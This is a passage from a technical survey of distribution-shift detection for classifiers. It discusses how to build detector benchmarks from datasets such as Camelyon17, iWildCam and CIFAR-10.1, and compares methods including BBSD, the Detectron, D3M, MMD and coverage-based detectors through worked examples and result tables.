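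Researchers also can't set the severity of a natural shift as they can set the σ of injected noise. For example, they can't make the fifth hospital's staining half as unusual. Mixing its patches with patches from the old hospitals lowers the affected fraction δ but leaves each new patch as unusual as before. To vary the severity, they have to look for domains that happen to differ by different amounts.

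In *SHIFT15M*, Kimura, Nakamura and Saito (2021) provide features of about 15 million fashion items that users of a Japanese site combined into outfits between 2010 and 2020. They trained classifiers to tell items from 2010 from those of each later year, and found this hard for years close to 2010 and easier for more distant ones. They attribute the change to fashion trends, but the site's growth could also be a cause, since the dataset has about 8,000 items from 2010 and 4.3 million from 2014. SHIFT15M's software can also inject a shift in the outcome by drawing source and target samples from the natural data with a chosen average number of "likes".

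Several things usually change at once in these datasets. In GlobalWheat, the camera, wheat variety, growth stage and planting density can all differ between sessions, and Koh and colleagues could not establish which of them mainly caused the drop in performance. If one detector beats another on such a dataset, the result doesn't show which change it detected. A benchmark that injects noise, rotation and class removal separately can show this. But testing one change at a time can miss harm that occurs only when changes combine. In FMoW, accuracy differed between regions only when the images also came from later years.

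### Turning a dataset into a detector test

WILDS has no official test for shift detectors, but its splits contain most of the data needed to build one. A researcher first takes a reference sample from source data that the deployed classifier was not trained on, because classifiers tend to be more confident on their training samples and BBSD could wrongly flag that difference as a shift. The researcher then draws control windows from other held-out source data and shifted windows of the same size from the new domain, and uses the detector to compare each window with the reference.

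This procedure goes wrong if samples from the same patient, slide or camera end up in both the reference and the control. Camelyon17's official validation patches from the source hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Patches are 96 pixels wide and start every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches can share two thirds of their pixels. A random split of these patches gives a control that resembles the reference much more closely than new slides from the same hospitals would.

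A worked example, with invented figures, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the detector compares average staining intensity, and that 20% of the variance in intensity lies between slides and 80% between patches on the same slide. With 1,000 reference patches and 1,000 control patches drawn at random from the same 30 slides, the difference in averages has a standard deviation of about 0.045, in units where the overall standard deviation is 1. A test at α = 0.05 then raises an alarm when the difference exceeds about 0.088. Now let the 1,000 new patches come from ten new slides from the same hospitals, with no shift at all. The variance of the difference becomes

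$$0.2\left(\tfrac{1}{30}+\tfrac{1}{10}\right)+\tfrac{1}{1000}+\tfrac{1}{1000}\approx 0.029,$$

which is a standard deviation of 0.17. The test would raise a false alarm about 60% of the time. The leaky benchmark would report a false-alarm rate of 5%, and would credit the detector with recognising a new hospital when almost any set of new slides could have triggered it.

The remedy is to assign whole slides to the reference or the control, and whole patients where one patient contributed several slides. In Camelyon17 this leaves very few slides for each. If a researcher retrains the classifier on six of the ten slides from each source hospital, each hospital has two left for the reference and two for the control. She could still draw hundreds of control windows, but all would come from the same six slides, so the estimated false-alarm rate would be much less precise than the number of windows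 suggests.

The original Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides from the same five hospitals, but WILDS uses only 50 because the other 950 have no tumour annotations. A shift detector doesn't need annotations, so the extra slides could supply many more controls, although without annotations a researcher could not keep the share of tumour patches at half.

For iWildCam, the right control depends on what the operator counts as a shift. The official unshifted sets contain photos the training cameras took on other days, and no burst is split between sets. A test with this control measures whether the detector responds to new cameras, which the operator of a camera network normally knows about already. If she expects to keep adding cameras, her source is the whole population of cameras, and the control should come from cameras outside the training set. But Koh and colleagues assigned cameras to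 the splits at random, so the test cameras come from the same population, and this control leaves no systematic shift to detect.

The number of cameras in a window also matters. Photos from a single camera share one background, so they differ from a reference that pools 243 cameras, even if that camera is one of the 243. If each shifted window comes from one new camera, each control window must come from one camera in the reference.

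Even the two official unshifted sets differ. The same classifiers averaged 82.5% accuracy on one and 75.7% on the other, a gap about ten times the sampling error expected if the photos were independent. The likely reason is that photos from one camera on one day tend to show the same animals, so the 7,000 to 8,000 photos in each set amount to far fewer independent observations. A detector that used one set as its reference and the other as its control could raise an alarm even though the cameras had not changed.

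### A small shift with a large cost

The shifts in WILDS are often obvious. With CIFAR-10.1, researchers tried to avoid a shift and did not quite succeed. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) investigated whether years of tuning models on the same 10,000 test images had made the published accuracies misleading. They collected a new test set of about 2,000 images, now called CIFAR-10.1, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could.

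CIFAR-10 is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures gathered by entering keywords into search engines. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword of every CIFAR-10 image and kept the 25 most common for each class, which together cover more than 95% of the dataset. The keywords matter because the classes have odd contents. For example, the most common keyword for aeroplanes is "stealth bomber". One author then chose new pictures for these keywords from Tiny Images, following the original instructions to annotators, and another removed unclear ones. The team sampled the final set to match the original keyword proportions and removed near-duplicates.

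All 30 classifiers they tested did worse on the new images. Common networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best fell from 97.1% to 93.0%. Classifiers that were better on the old images were generally also better on the new ones, and a straight line describes the relation well:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.62 \times \text{old accuracy} - 65.5,$$

with both accuracies in percent. A classifier that scored 95% on the original set would be expected to score about 88% on the new one. If repeated tuning had caused the drop, the most recent and accurate models should have lost the most, but they lost the least. Recht and colleagues conclude that even a minute natural change in the images can be costly.

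It is uncertain exactly what changed. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), a follow-up that extends the work to a second dataset, reports that matching an existing dataset's distribution is surprisingly difficult and that changes in how people annotate images can make a dataset considerably harder. It also notes that spare images from the original collection could have helped determine the cause.

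CIFAR-10.1 is useful for testing detectors because its images come from the same collection as the original CIFAR-10 images and match them in resolution and keywords, yet a typical classifier makes about twice as many errors on them. The control is also simple to build by splitting the original test images at random. The main limitation is that CIFAR-10.1 has only about 2,000 images, which is enough for two separate windows of 1,000, so any further windows of that size must reuse images.

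### Concept shift in tables of data

The correct label for an image usually depends only on what the image shows, so a photo of an impala has the same label whichever camera took it. Records about people, however, often omit things that affect the outcome. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies natural shifts in five tabular datasets, three from the US census and two about traffic, and builds the WhyShift benchmark from them.

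They divide each drop in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to concept shift. Let R_P(x) be the model's error rate on people with input x in the source, and R_Q(x) its error rate on people with the same input in the target. Let S be a distribution concentrated on inputs that are common in both, with density proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The total increase in error is then

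$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle term compares the same inputs in source and target, so it measures concept shift. In the other two terms, only the inputs change. The table gives results for seven selected shifts.

| Dataset | Source and target | Accuracy drop, points | Share due to concept shift |
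|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Mobility | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi | New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health coverage | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Road accidents | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health coverage | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Younger to older people | 11.2 | 0% |

The last row is an injected shift. Liu, Wang and colleagues created it by sampling different age groups within California, because they had found so few natural shifts in which changed inputs did most of the damage. Among 169 pairs of source and target with a drop of more than 8 points, they attribute most of the drop to concept shift in 87.2% of cases. (Elsewhere in the paper they put the share that is primarily concept shift at 80%.)

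The study compared 22 training methods using more than 86,000 model configurations, but its finding about concept shift rests on one well-tuned XGBoost model for each pair. That finding also mainly concerns differences between places, and the one natural shift over time in the table shows the opposite pattern.

A test that receives only inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, but it may well raise an alarm on this data, because people in California and Puerto Rico also differ in many recorded ways. The percentages describe only where the lost accuracy came from, so the inputs can differ even when those differences explain little of the loss. The detector would be reacting mostly to such differences, and the strength of its alarm would be a poor indicator of how much accuracy the model had lost.

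The type of shift also depends on which variables the data include. When Liu, Wang and colleagues added ENG, a census variable for how well a person speaks English, the drop from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Without ENG, the model can't distinguish between two people who have the same job and education but different prospects, so a change in how many people speak English well appears as a change in P(Y|X). When ENG is included, the same change is a covariate shift, which a detector can find.

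## How detectors perform on natural shifts

A drop in a classifier's accuracy under a natural shift doesn't show whether a detector would have detected the shift from the inputs alone. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, tested nine detectors on three natural shifts: CIFAR-10.1, the move to a new hospital in Camelyon17, and a change of country in heart patients' records. They gave the detectors windows of only 10, 20 or 50 samples. Two of the detectors are versions of their own method, the Detectron, which they designed to detect shifts that make the deployed classifier unreliable.

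### How the Detectron works

Many classifiers can fit the same training data equally well. They tend to agree on new inputs that resemble that data but can disagree on unfamiliar ones, because the training data doesn't determine which classifier is right there. The Detectron therefore trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed classifier f on source data and disagree with it on the window. It raises an alarm if disagreeing with f is easier on the window than on ordinary source data.

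Each new classifier starts as a copy of f. The operator continues to train it on the labelled source data, where it must still give the correct answers, and on the window, where it must avoid f's predictions. If there are only two classes, she can reverse f's predictions and use them as labels. For N classes, Ginsberg and colleagues use the loss

$$\tilde\ell(x) = -\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\log \hat y_c(x),$$

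where ŷ_c(x) is the probability that the copy assigns to class c. This loss is smallest when the copy gives no probability to the class that f predicted and divides it equally among the others. A more obvious approach would be to maximise the ordinary loss for f's prediction, but that loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, which makes training unstable.

The total loss is the ordinary loss over the source samples plus λ times the disagreement loss over the window, with λ = 1/(m + 1) for a window of m samples. If one correct answer on source data is worth one point, then contradicting f on all 50 images of a window is worth 50/51 of a point. The copy should therefore contradict f only where it can do so without losing correct answers on source data. Real training losses vary continuously, so this holds only roughly, and Ginsberg and colleagues also stop training if accuracy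 on separate source data falls by more than five percentage points.

A single copy may not disagree with f on every image where it could. So the operator removes the images on which the first copy disagrees with f, trains another copy on the rest, and repeats this for up to five copies in total. The disagreement rate φ is the share of images in the window on which at least one copy disagrees with f.

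A large network can learn to contradict f on almost any 50 images by memorising them, so a high φ is weak evidence of a shift by itself. The operator runs the same procedure on 100 windows of the same size from unseen source data, and raises an alarm only if φ is higher on the new window than on 95% of them. For example, if the copies contradict f on at most 20 of the 50 images in 95 of the source windows, an alarm requires them to contradict f on at least 21 images in the new window.

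This calibration lets the Detectron use every image in the window for both training and testing. A domain classifier has to hold some images back, because its accuracy on its training images would be too high. The Detectron's disagreement rate is too high for the same reason, but when there is no shift, the source windows' rates are too high by the same amount. Ginsberg and colleagues prove that a higher disagreement rate on unseen samples implies a shift, but the proof doesn't cover the version they use, which measures disagreement on the training samples. That version's false-alarm rate depends on the calibration. With 100 source windows, a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms could plausibly give anything from 2% to 10%.

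For each image, the entropy version of the Detectron averages the class probabilities from f and the copies and calculates the entropy of that average. It then uses a KS test to compare the entropies in the new window with those in a source window, again with a threshold calibrated on source data. This version can register a large drop in the probability a copy assigns to f's predicted class, even if the copy still predicts that class.

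The method requires far more computation than BBSD. Calibration can take up to 500 training runs for each window size, though the operator can complete these before deployment. Each new window then requires up to five more runs. The runs can be short because each copy starts from f. In one experiment with 100 images, about ten training batches were enough for an AUROC close to 1 on CIFAR-10.1. Training for too long makes the test useless because the copies eventually disagree with f on every image in both source and target windows. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when the disagreement rate on source windows is about 50%.

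### Nine detectors with 50 samples

The heart data come from the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. The source data cover patients from Cleveland and Hungary, and the target data cover patients from Switzerland and Long Beach. The classifier predicts heart disease from nine measurements, such as age, cholesterol and maximum heart rate.

All three shifts are harmful. Accuracy falls from 87% to 77% on CIFAR-10.1 and from 93% to 81% at the new hospital in Camelyon17. For heart disease, the AUROC of a model made of decision trees falls from 0.88 to 0.70, and a small neural network's falls from 0.85 to 0.42, which is worse than random guessing.

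Ginsberg and colleagues compare the Detectron with seven baselines. Four are BBSD, deep-kernel MMD, the domain-classifier test, and the relative Mahalanobis distance, an outlier score based on how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training classes. Two use a deep ensemble, a set of ordinary classifiers trained with different random seeds. One of these tests how often the classifiers disagree, and the other tests how uncertain they are on average. The seventh, H-divergence, fits generative models to the source, the target and a mixture of both, and tests whether the mixture is harder to model.

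The table gives detection rates for windows of 50 samples at a 5% false-alarm rate. Each rate comes from 100 random windows, so its standard error is at most five percentage points.

| Detector | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | UCI Heart Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 12% | 87% | 46% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 4% | 89% | 66% |
| Deep ensemble, disagreement | 74% | 13% | 32% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 68% | 82% | 64% |
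| Domain classifier | 4% | 59% | 98% |
| Deep-kernel MMD | 5% | 69% | 27% |
| H-divergence | 4% | 23% | 37% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 83% | 96% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 92% | 100% | 100% |

The entropy version of the Detectron has the highest detection rate on every dataset, but its lead over the baselines depends on the window size and the shift. With 10 samples, it detects the shift in 97% of Camelyon17 windows and 45% of heart-disease windows, compared with 42% and 15% for the best baselines. On CIFAR-10.1, it detects the shift in 35% of 10-image windows, compared with 33% for the ensemble's entropy, a difference well within sampling error. On the heart data, the domain classifier matches it at about 40 patients, and several other baselines do at 100.

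Ginsberg and colleagues also tried ProjNorm, other researchers' method for predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data. It detected CIFAR-10.1 in 39% of windows of 50 images and needed about 500 images to reach 99%.

The Camelyon17 result probably overstates how well the Detectron detects a new hospital, because Ginsberg and colleagues use the official WILDS split. In that split, held-out source patches can overlap training patches. A copy that has to agree with f on a training patch will nearly always agree with it on an overlapping patch too, which keeps disagreement low in the source windows. Patches from a new slide don't overlap the training patches, so the copy is freer to disagree with f on them, even if the slide comes from a hospital in the training data.

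The heart data have a different weakness, their small size. The target has only about 320 patients, so each appears in about 15 of the 100 windows of 50 patients. The calibration windows come from about 120 unseen source patients. The standard errors account for the random choice of windows, but not for how the detectors might perform on other patients from the same places.

### The order of the baselines changes

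The best baseline differs by dataset. Ensemble disagreement ranks first on CIFAR-10.1, at 74%, but last on Camelyon17, at 13%. The domain classifier does no better than chance on CIFAR-10.1 but detects the heart-disease shift almost every time. These differences are many times larger than the standard errors.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are, from 1 if they are identical to −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The following values were calculated from the table for the seven baselines and are not published results. Tied methods are given their average rank.

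| Pair of datasets | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17 | −0.19 |
| CIFAR-10.1 and UCI Heart Disease | −0.44 |
| Camelyon17 and UCI Heart Disease | +0.43 |

With only seven methods, a correlation would have to be at least about 0.79 in either direction to be distinguishable from zero, and none of these is. Removing a single method can also change them a lot. The correlation between CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17 rises from −0.19 to +0.33 without ensemble disagreement, and the one between Camelyon17 and the heart data rises from +0.43 to +0.77 without the domain classifier. Four of the seven baselines have rates of 4% or 5% on CIFAR-10.1, so their order there is due to chance. The correlations therefore can't establish that rankings on natural shifts are unrelated in general, but they don't support choosing a detector for one natural shift because it ranked well on another.

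The reversals may be due to differences between the shifts. CIFAR-10.1 contains the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, but more of its images are hard to classify. Networks trained with different seeds tend to disagree on hard images, while a domain classifier trained on 25 images from each set has almost no difference to learn. In Camelyon17, the unfamiliar staining probably shifts the predictions of all ensemble members in the same direction. With only two classes, their confidence can change considerably without changing the class any of them predicts, which would explain why the ensemble's entropy detects the shift in 82% of windows and its disagreement in 13%.

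On the heart data, part of the domain classifier's advantage may come from the experiment's design. Ginsberg and colleagues used decision trees for the domain classifier and the Detectron but neural networks for the other methods, and trees often work better on small tabular datasets. They also used an algorithm to fill in missing measurements. If the hospitals differed in which measurements were missing, the filled-in values could help a domain classifier tell source from target even where the patients were alike.

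The ranking of detectors can also change within one dataset. On Camelyon17, deep-kernel MMD is the best baseline with 10 or 20 patches but fourth with 50. Koch and colleagues found the domain classifier clearly better than BBSD on patches from the same five hospitals, but in this comparison the domain classifier scores 59% and BBSD 87%. Their domain classifier was trained on a large set of target patches before it was applied to a window, while the one here was trained on 25.

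With 50 samples, the ensemble's entropy is not the best baseline on any of the three datasets, but it has the highest average of the baselines, at 71%. The domain classifier is next, at 54%. In this comparison, the ensemble's entropy would have been the best choice for an operator who didn't know what kind of shift to expect and could not run the Detectron.

### How many images the deep kernel needs

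The deep-kernel test detected CIFAR-10.1 in 5% of windows of 50 images, which is no higher than its expected false-alarm rate. It flagged 10% of windows of 20 images and 24% of windows of 10. More data cannot make a real difference harder to find, so the 24% probably reflects an unreliable test at that size.

In 2020, Liu and colleagues reported much better results for the same test on the same shift. They trained the kernel on 1,000 images from each dataset and tested it on another 1,031 from each, so every repetition used the whole of CIFAR-10.1. The deep kernel rejected the null hypothesis in 74.4% of tests. A domain classifier's rejection rate was 45.2% when they measured its accuracy and 52.9% when they compared its average raw outputs. A Gaussian kernel with an optimised width reached 31.6%. Of two older kernel methods, the one that compares the samples at a few chosen locations reached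 58.8%, and the one that compares them at a few chosen frequencies reached 17.1%.

*Meta Two-Sample Testing* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) connects the two results with experiments on intermediate numbers of images. It trained the same tests on 100 or 200 images from each dataset and varied the number of test images. The table combines the three studies' results, with the domain classifier scored by accuracy.

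| Training images per dataset | Test images per dataset | Deep kernel | Domain classifier | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 for training and testing together | | 5% | 4% | – |
| 100 | 200 | 10% | 6% | 9% |
| 100 | 500 | 22% | 6% | 14% |
| 100 | 900 | 42% | 6% | 28% |
| 200 | 900 | 44% | 6% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1,031 | 74% | 45% | 32% |

The domain classifier has too few training images. After training on 100 or 200 images from each set, it cannot tell the two sets apart at all, so more test images don't help. Even against CIFAR-100, a similar collection of photographs with different classes, it detects the difference in only 7% of tests after training on 100 images per set and testing on 900.

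With 1,000 training images per set, the domain classifier learns only a little about CIFAR-10.1. Its detection rate of 45% with 2,062 test images corresponds to an accuracy of about 52% by the power formula of Lopez-Paz and Oquab. Liu and colleagues point out that Recht and colleagues trained their own domain classifier and found no significant difference between the two image sets, which is less surprising given this low accuracy.

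The Gaussian kernel behaves in the opposite way. It has only one parameter to learn, the width, so its rate hardly changes when the training set grows from 200 to 1,000 images, but more test images help it. The deep kernel, which has a whole network to train, benefits from more training images and more test images.

An operator with few target images could instead prepare a kernel in advance. In 2021, Liu and colleagues trained many kernels on related comparisons built from CIFAR-10's labelled training images, then used 100 images from each dataset only to weight the kernels. The method detected CIFAR-10.1 in 28% of tests with 200 test images, 73% with 500 and 97% with 900. An ordinary deep kernel given the same extra CIFAR-10 images without their labels reached 13%, 33% and 75%.

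The labels therefore contributed something beyond the extra images. The Detectron also relies on labelled source data, and it reached 92% with 50 images from CIFAR-10.1. The two experiments differ too much to compare exactly, but both suggest that a detector needs fewer target images if it has already learned which visual differences matter for classification.

### Aerial photographs and ready-made detectors

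Many operators will use a detector from a software library rather than train one of these. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tested two open-source libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML. They did so with drones in mind, since a drone may have to monitor its own image classifier with little computing power.

They trained classifiers on RESISC45, a collection of aerial photographs sorted by type of scene, and tested them on UCMerced, which other researchers had collected independently. They kept only the types of scene that occur in both. The accuracy of a small network, ResNet-18, fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. A vision transformer's accuracy fell about half as much, from 98.8% to 91.5%. Every network they tested lost less accuracy on a third collection, AID.

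The detectors compare the network's features, taken just before its final layer, in windows of 16, 32 or 64 photographs. Almansour and Tonguz used four tests from Alibi-Detect: MMD, the KS test, the Cramér–von Mises test and a test based on differences in density. The Cramér–von Mises test adds up the squared gaps between two cumulative curves, while the KS test uses only the largest gap. They also used NannyML's KS test and its Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and Wasserstein distances between distributions.

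For the shift from RESISC45 to UCMerced with ResNet-18, detection rates generally rose with window size, but by very different amounts. The Cramér–von Mises test already had a consistently high rate with 16 photographs, while NannyML's Hellinger detector had a low rate in small windows and improved as they grew. Each detector's results also varied with the network and the target dataset, so a window large enough for one classifier may be too small for another.

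Shifts are hard to detect in small windows, as a calculation for the KS test illustrates. ResNet-18 produces 512 features per image. If a detector tests each one with a Bonferroni correction and has a large reference sample, it flags a window of 16 images only when the cumulative curves of the window and the reference differ by at least about 0.56 on one or more features. The required gap falls to 0.39 for a window of 32 and 0.28 for a window of 64. With only 16 images, the detector could easily miss a shift that changes many features slightly.

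Almansour and Tonguz give no false-alarm rates for the window tests, so the Cramér–von Mises test's high detection rate with 16 photographs may only mean that it raises too many false alarms in small windows. The study gives useful evidence of how each detector responds to larger windows, but it does not rank the detectors reliably.

Almansour and Tonguz also tested six outlier detectors from a third library, PyTorch-OOD, on single photographs. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.77, and they conclude that these methods are fast but only moderately accurate. Much of the apparent disadvantage comes from judging one photograph at a time, and a detector that is weak on single photographs can still detect shifts well when its scores are averaged over several. If the scores for source and target photographs followed normal distributions with equal variance and the photographs were independent, averaging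 over 16 photographs would detect between about 94% and 99% of shifted windows at a 5% false-alarm rate. Real scores won't follow this model exactly, and photographs from one flight are not independent, so the true rates would probably be lower.

The outlier detectors took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per photograph. Almansour and Tonguz also measured the computing time of the window tests, but not the time needed to collect a window, which depends on the application. For a drone that takes one usable photograph per second, increasing the window from 16 to 64 photographs delays the decision by 48 seconds, which may matter more than any difference in computing time.

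### Successors to the Detectron, and harmless shifts

The Detectron comparison, like a benchmark built only from WILDS, contains no harmless shifts, so it can't show whether a detector would ignore them. Ginsberg and colleagues report some evidence that disagreement is related to errors. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the classifier's accuracy on the remaining images rose as more copies removed the images on which they disagreed with the classifier. The removed images therefore included a disproportionate number that the classifier had got wrong.

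The Detectron can still raise an alarm when the deployed classifier remains accurate, because Ginsberg and colleagues define a shift as harmful if several classifiers of the same type all do well on the source but disagree more often on the target. This definition doesn't refer to the accuracy of the deployed classifier. If every pneumonia X-ray in the training data carried a small mark in one corner, a classifier could learn to recognise either diseased lungs or the mark. A deployed classifier that recognised diseased lungs would remain accurate at a hospital that didn't use the mark. The Detectron could nevertheless train a copy that relied on the mark, find that the two disagreed, and raise an alarm.

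The opposite error occurs when the type of classifier is too simple. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane, where a curve separates the true classes. If the operator uses only straight lines, every line that fits the source data gives the same answers on the new points, so the Detectron finds no disagreement even where those answers are wrong. With curves of the right complexity, it detects a distant shift but not a nearby one, and with more flexible curves it detects both. Ginsberg and colleagues think overly simple classifiers are less of a danger in practice, because they would often perform badly on source data too and nobody would deploy them.

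Unnecessary alarms can also cause harm. Ginsberg and colleagues give the example of patients who receive worse care because the Detectron's alarm stops their hospital from using a diagnostic model. They recommend collecting more varied training data as the main way to make a model reliable, with detection as an additional safeguard.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) address harmless shifts in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*. Their co-authors include Krishnan, one of the Detectron's developers. They object that the Detectron is not guaranteed to avoid alarms on harmless shifts and that it needs the original training data after deployment, which privacy rules may forbid for medical records. Their method, D3M, avoids retraining by preparing a range of possible classifiers in advance.

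In D3M, the final layer of the network produces a probability distribution over its outputs for each input, rather than a single set of outputs. Averaging over this distribution gives the deployed model's prediction ȳ. Drawing from it K times gives K alternative sets of predictions for a window of m samples. The test statistic is the highest disagreement rate among them,

$$\phi=\max_{1\le k\le K}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\{\hat y_i^{(k)}\ne\bar y_i\},$$

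where ŷ_i^(k) is the prediction for sample i in the k-th draw. Before deployment, the operator calculates φ for many windows of held-out source data. Afterwards, she raises an alarm if φ for a new window reaches the level that only 5% of the source windows exceeded. She no longer needs the training data, and each new window requires only one pass through the network and some random draws.

D3M is less able than the Detectron to search for disagreement because it varies only the last layer, so most of its alternative predictions agree with the deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues increase the variety by smoothing the class probabilities and sampling each predicted class from them. As a result, φ depends heavily on the model's uncertainty about each input. D3M may therefore miss a shift on which the model is confidently wrong, whereas the Detectron could train a copy that contradicts the model.

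Nguyen and colleagues test D3M on the Detectron's three datasets and on hospital records, where the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They report that D3M raises few false alarms on harmless shifts and detects harmful ones at rates competitive with the baselines, though not always higher. They also prove that D3M can distinguish the two kinds of shift, but only under assumptions about how the inputs change and how those inputs relate to the correct answers.

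The Detectron remains in use. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) chose it over deep-kernel MMD and H-divergence because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 samples. *Suitability Filter* (2025), which presents a statistical framework for evaluating deployed classifiers, covers more of WILDS, with experiments on the satellite images of FMoW, the cell images of RxRx1 and the online comments of CivilComments. CivilComments is an especially useful addition to the hospital data and CIFAR-10.1 because it tests subpopulation shift.

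## Whether detectors rank differently on injected and natural shifts

Detectors rank differently on injected and natural shifts, but their ranking can change just as much from one natural shift to another. The best evidence comes from studies that run the same detectors on both kinds, because separate papers also differ in their classifiers, sample sizes and tuning. Two such studies use ImageNet. Their natural images come from collections that researchers assembled to be difficult or unusual, so these shifts are less typical of ordinary deployment than a change of hospital or camera.

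### Seven detectors on ImageNet

In *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv compare seven detectors on 16 injected settings (adversarial changes, noise, rotation and zoom) and two collected sets, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O. The source is a sample of 49,000 ImageNet validation images, and the windows contain 10 to 1,000 images. They test three networks over 15 random splits, but report separate scores only for ResNet-50 on four of the 18 shifts.

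Four of the detectors apply either KS tests or MMD to the network's class probabilities or to its features. The one that applies KS tests to the class probabilities is BBSD. Two more reduce each image to a single number, either the top class probability or the entropy, and compare its average in the window with its average in the source.

The seventh is the study's own coverage-based detector. It uses entropy to measure the network's confidence in each image, and finds ten confidence thresholds that known shares of source images exceed. If b_j is the lowest plausible share for threshold j, and ĉ_j is the share of the window that exceeds it, the statistic is the average shortfall:

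$$V=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\max\big(0,\;b_j-\hat c_j\big).$$

If at least 40% of source images should exceed a threshold and only 25% of those in the window do, the shortfall is 15 percentage points. The detector stores only the ten thresholds and bounds, so a decision takes less than a millisecond. BBSD takes 95 seconds when comparing the window with a million source images.

Because V counts only shortfalls, the detector would miss a shift that made the network more confident, such as the removal of a difficult class. The benchmark injects no shift of this kind, and all 16 of its injected settings lower ResNet-50's accuracy.

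The table gives AUROC for the four shifts that have separate scores, averaged here over the seven window sizes. The FGSM attack lowers ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.4% to 75.2%, and the zoom, which shrinks the image slightly, lowers it to 78.6%.

| Detector | FGSM | Zoom | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-based | 88% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| Class probabilities, KS (BBSD) | 71% | 74% | 90% | 100% |
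| Features, MMD | 65% | 42% | 98% | 100% |
| Average top probability | 57% | 56% | 47% | 100% |
| Average entropy | 57% | 61% | 56% | 100% |
| Features, KS | 50% | 39% | 97% | 100% |
| Class probabilities, MMD | 46% | 50% | 86% | 100% |

The detectors cannot be ranked on ImageNet-A, because all of them detect it almost perfectly even in windows of ten images. Their ranking changes across the other three shifts. The rank correlation is +0.68 between the two injected shifts, FGSM and the zoom, +0.25 between FGSM and ImageNet-O, and −0.36 between the zoom and ImageNet-O. With seven detectors, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

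The scores are also imprecise. If each one is computed from 15 shifted and 15 unshifted windows, as the 15 splits suggest, a detector that could not detect shifts at all would usually score between 29% and 71% at a given window size. This imprecision probably explains most of the scores below 50%.

One reversal in ranking between an injected and a natural shift is too large to attribute to chance. On windows of 1,000 zoomed images, KS tests on class probabilities score 100% and KS tests on features score 41%. On windows of 20 images from ImageNet-O, which is a natural shift, the tests on class probabilities score 70% and those on features score 97%.

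A likely reason is that the zoom barely changes what the image shows but makes the network slightly less certain. The tiny probabilities for most of the other classes then rise, which a KS test can detect. The objects in ImageNet-O belong to none of ImageNet's classes. They produce unusual features even when the network assigns them to one of those classes with high confidence.

Both collected sets consist of images selected with a ResNet-50 to be hard for classifiers. ImageNet-A contains images that the network misclassified, and ImageNet-O contains unfamiliar objects that it classified confidently. The two detectors that average the network's confidence or entropy detect ImageNet-A easily, but score only 56% and 58% on ImageNet-O with 100 images. Their scores therefore depend heavily on how the images were filtered, and may be a poor guide to how these detectors would do on unfiltered natural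 images.

The coverage-based detector performs better on ImageNet-O because it uses the whole range of confidence. In an example window of 1,000 images, about as many images as usual exceed the lowest threshold, but too few exceed the higher ones. The shortfall is largest at the threshold that about 40% of source images should exceed. An average can fail to reflect this change if a drop in very uncertain images offsets the drop in very certain ones.

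Bar-Shalom and colleagues rank BBSD second overall, but their overall scores cover 16 injected settings and only two collected sets. A benchmark with more sets like ImageNet-O would favour the tests on features. The order also depends on the deployed network. With windows of 500 images, BBSD scores 99% on ResNet-50, compared with 87% for the average top probability, but on a small vision transformer it scores 95%, compared with 97%.

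### Drawings, unfamiliar objects and corruptions

*Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge et al., 2024) turns 14 outlier detectors into window detectors. Each detector scores every image, and a KS test compares the window's scores with those of 1,000 clean images. The paper tests windows from two collected sets. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, tattoos, origami and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. OpenImage-O contains photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

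Dadalto and colleagues test injected shifts on ImageNet-C with a different measure. They gradually increase the severity of corruptions in a stream of images, slide a window of 64 images along it, and calculate how closely the average score follows the classifier's true accuracy. The table covers the seven methods for which they give results on all three datasets, and a combination of all 14.

| Score | ImageNet-R, AUROC | OpenImage-O, AUROC | ImageNet-C, correlation with accuracy |
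|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's combination of all 14 | 94.3% | 95.7% | 0.96 |
| Distance between outputs (Igeood) | 91.0% | 93.3% | 0.95 |
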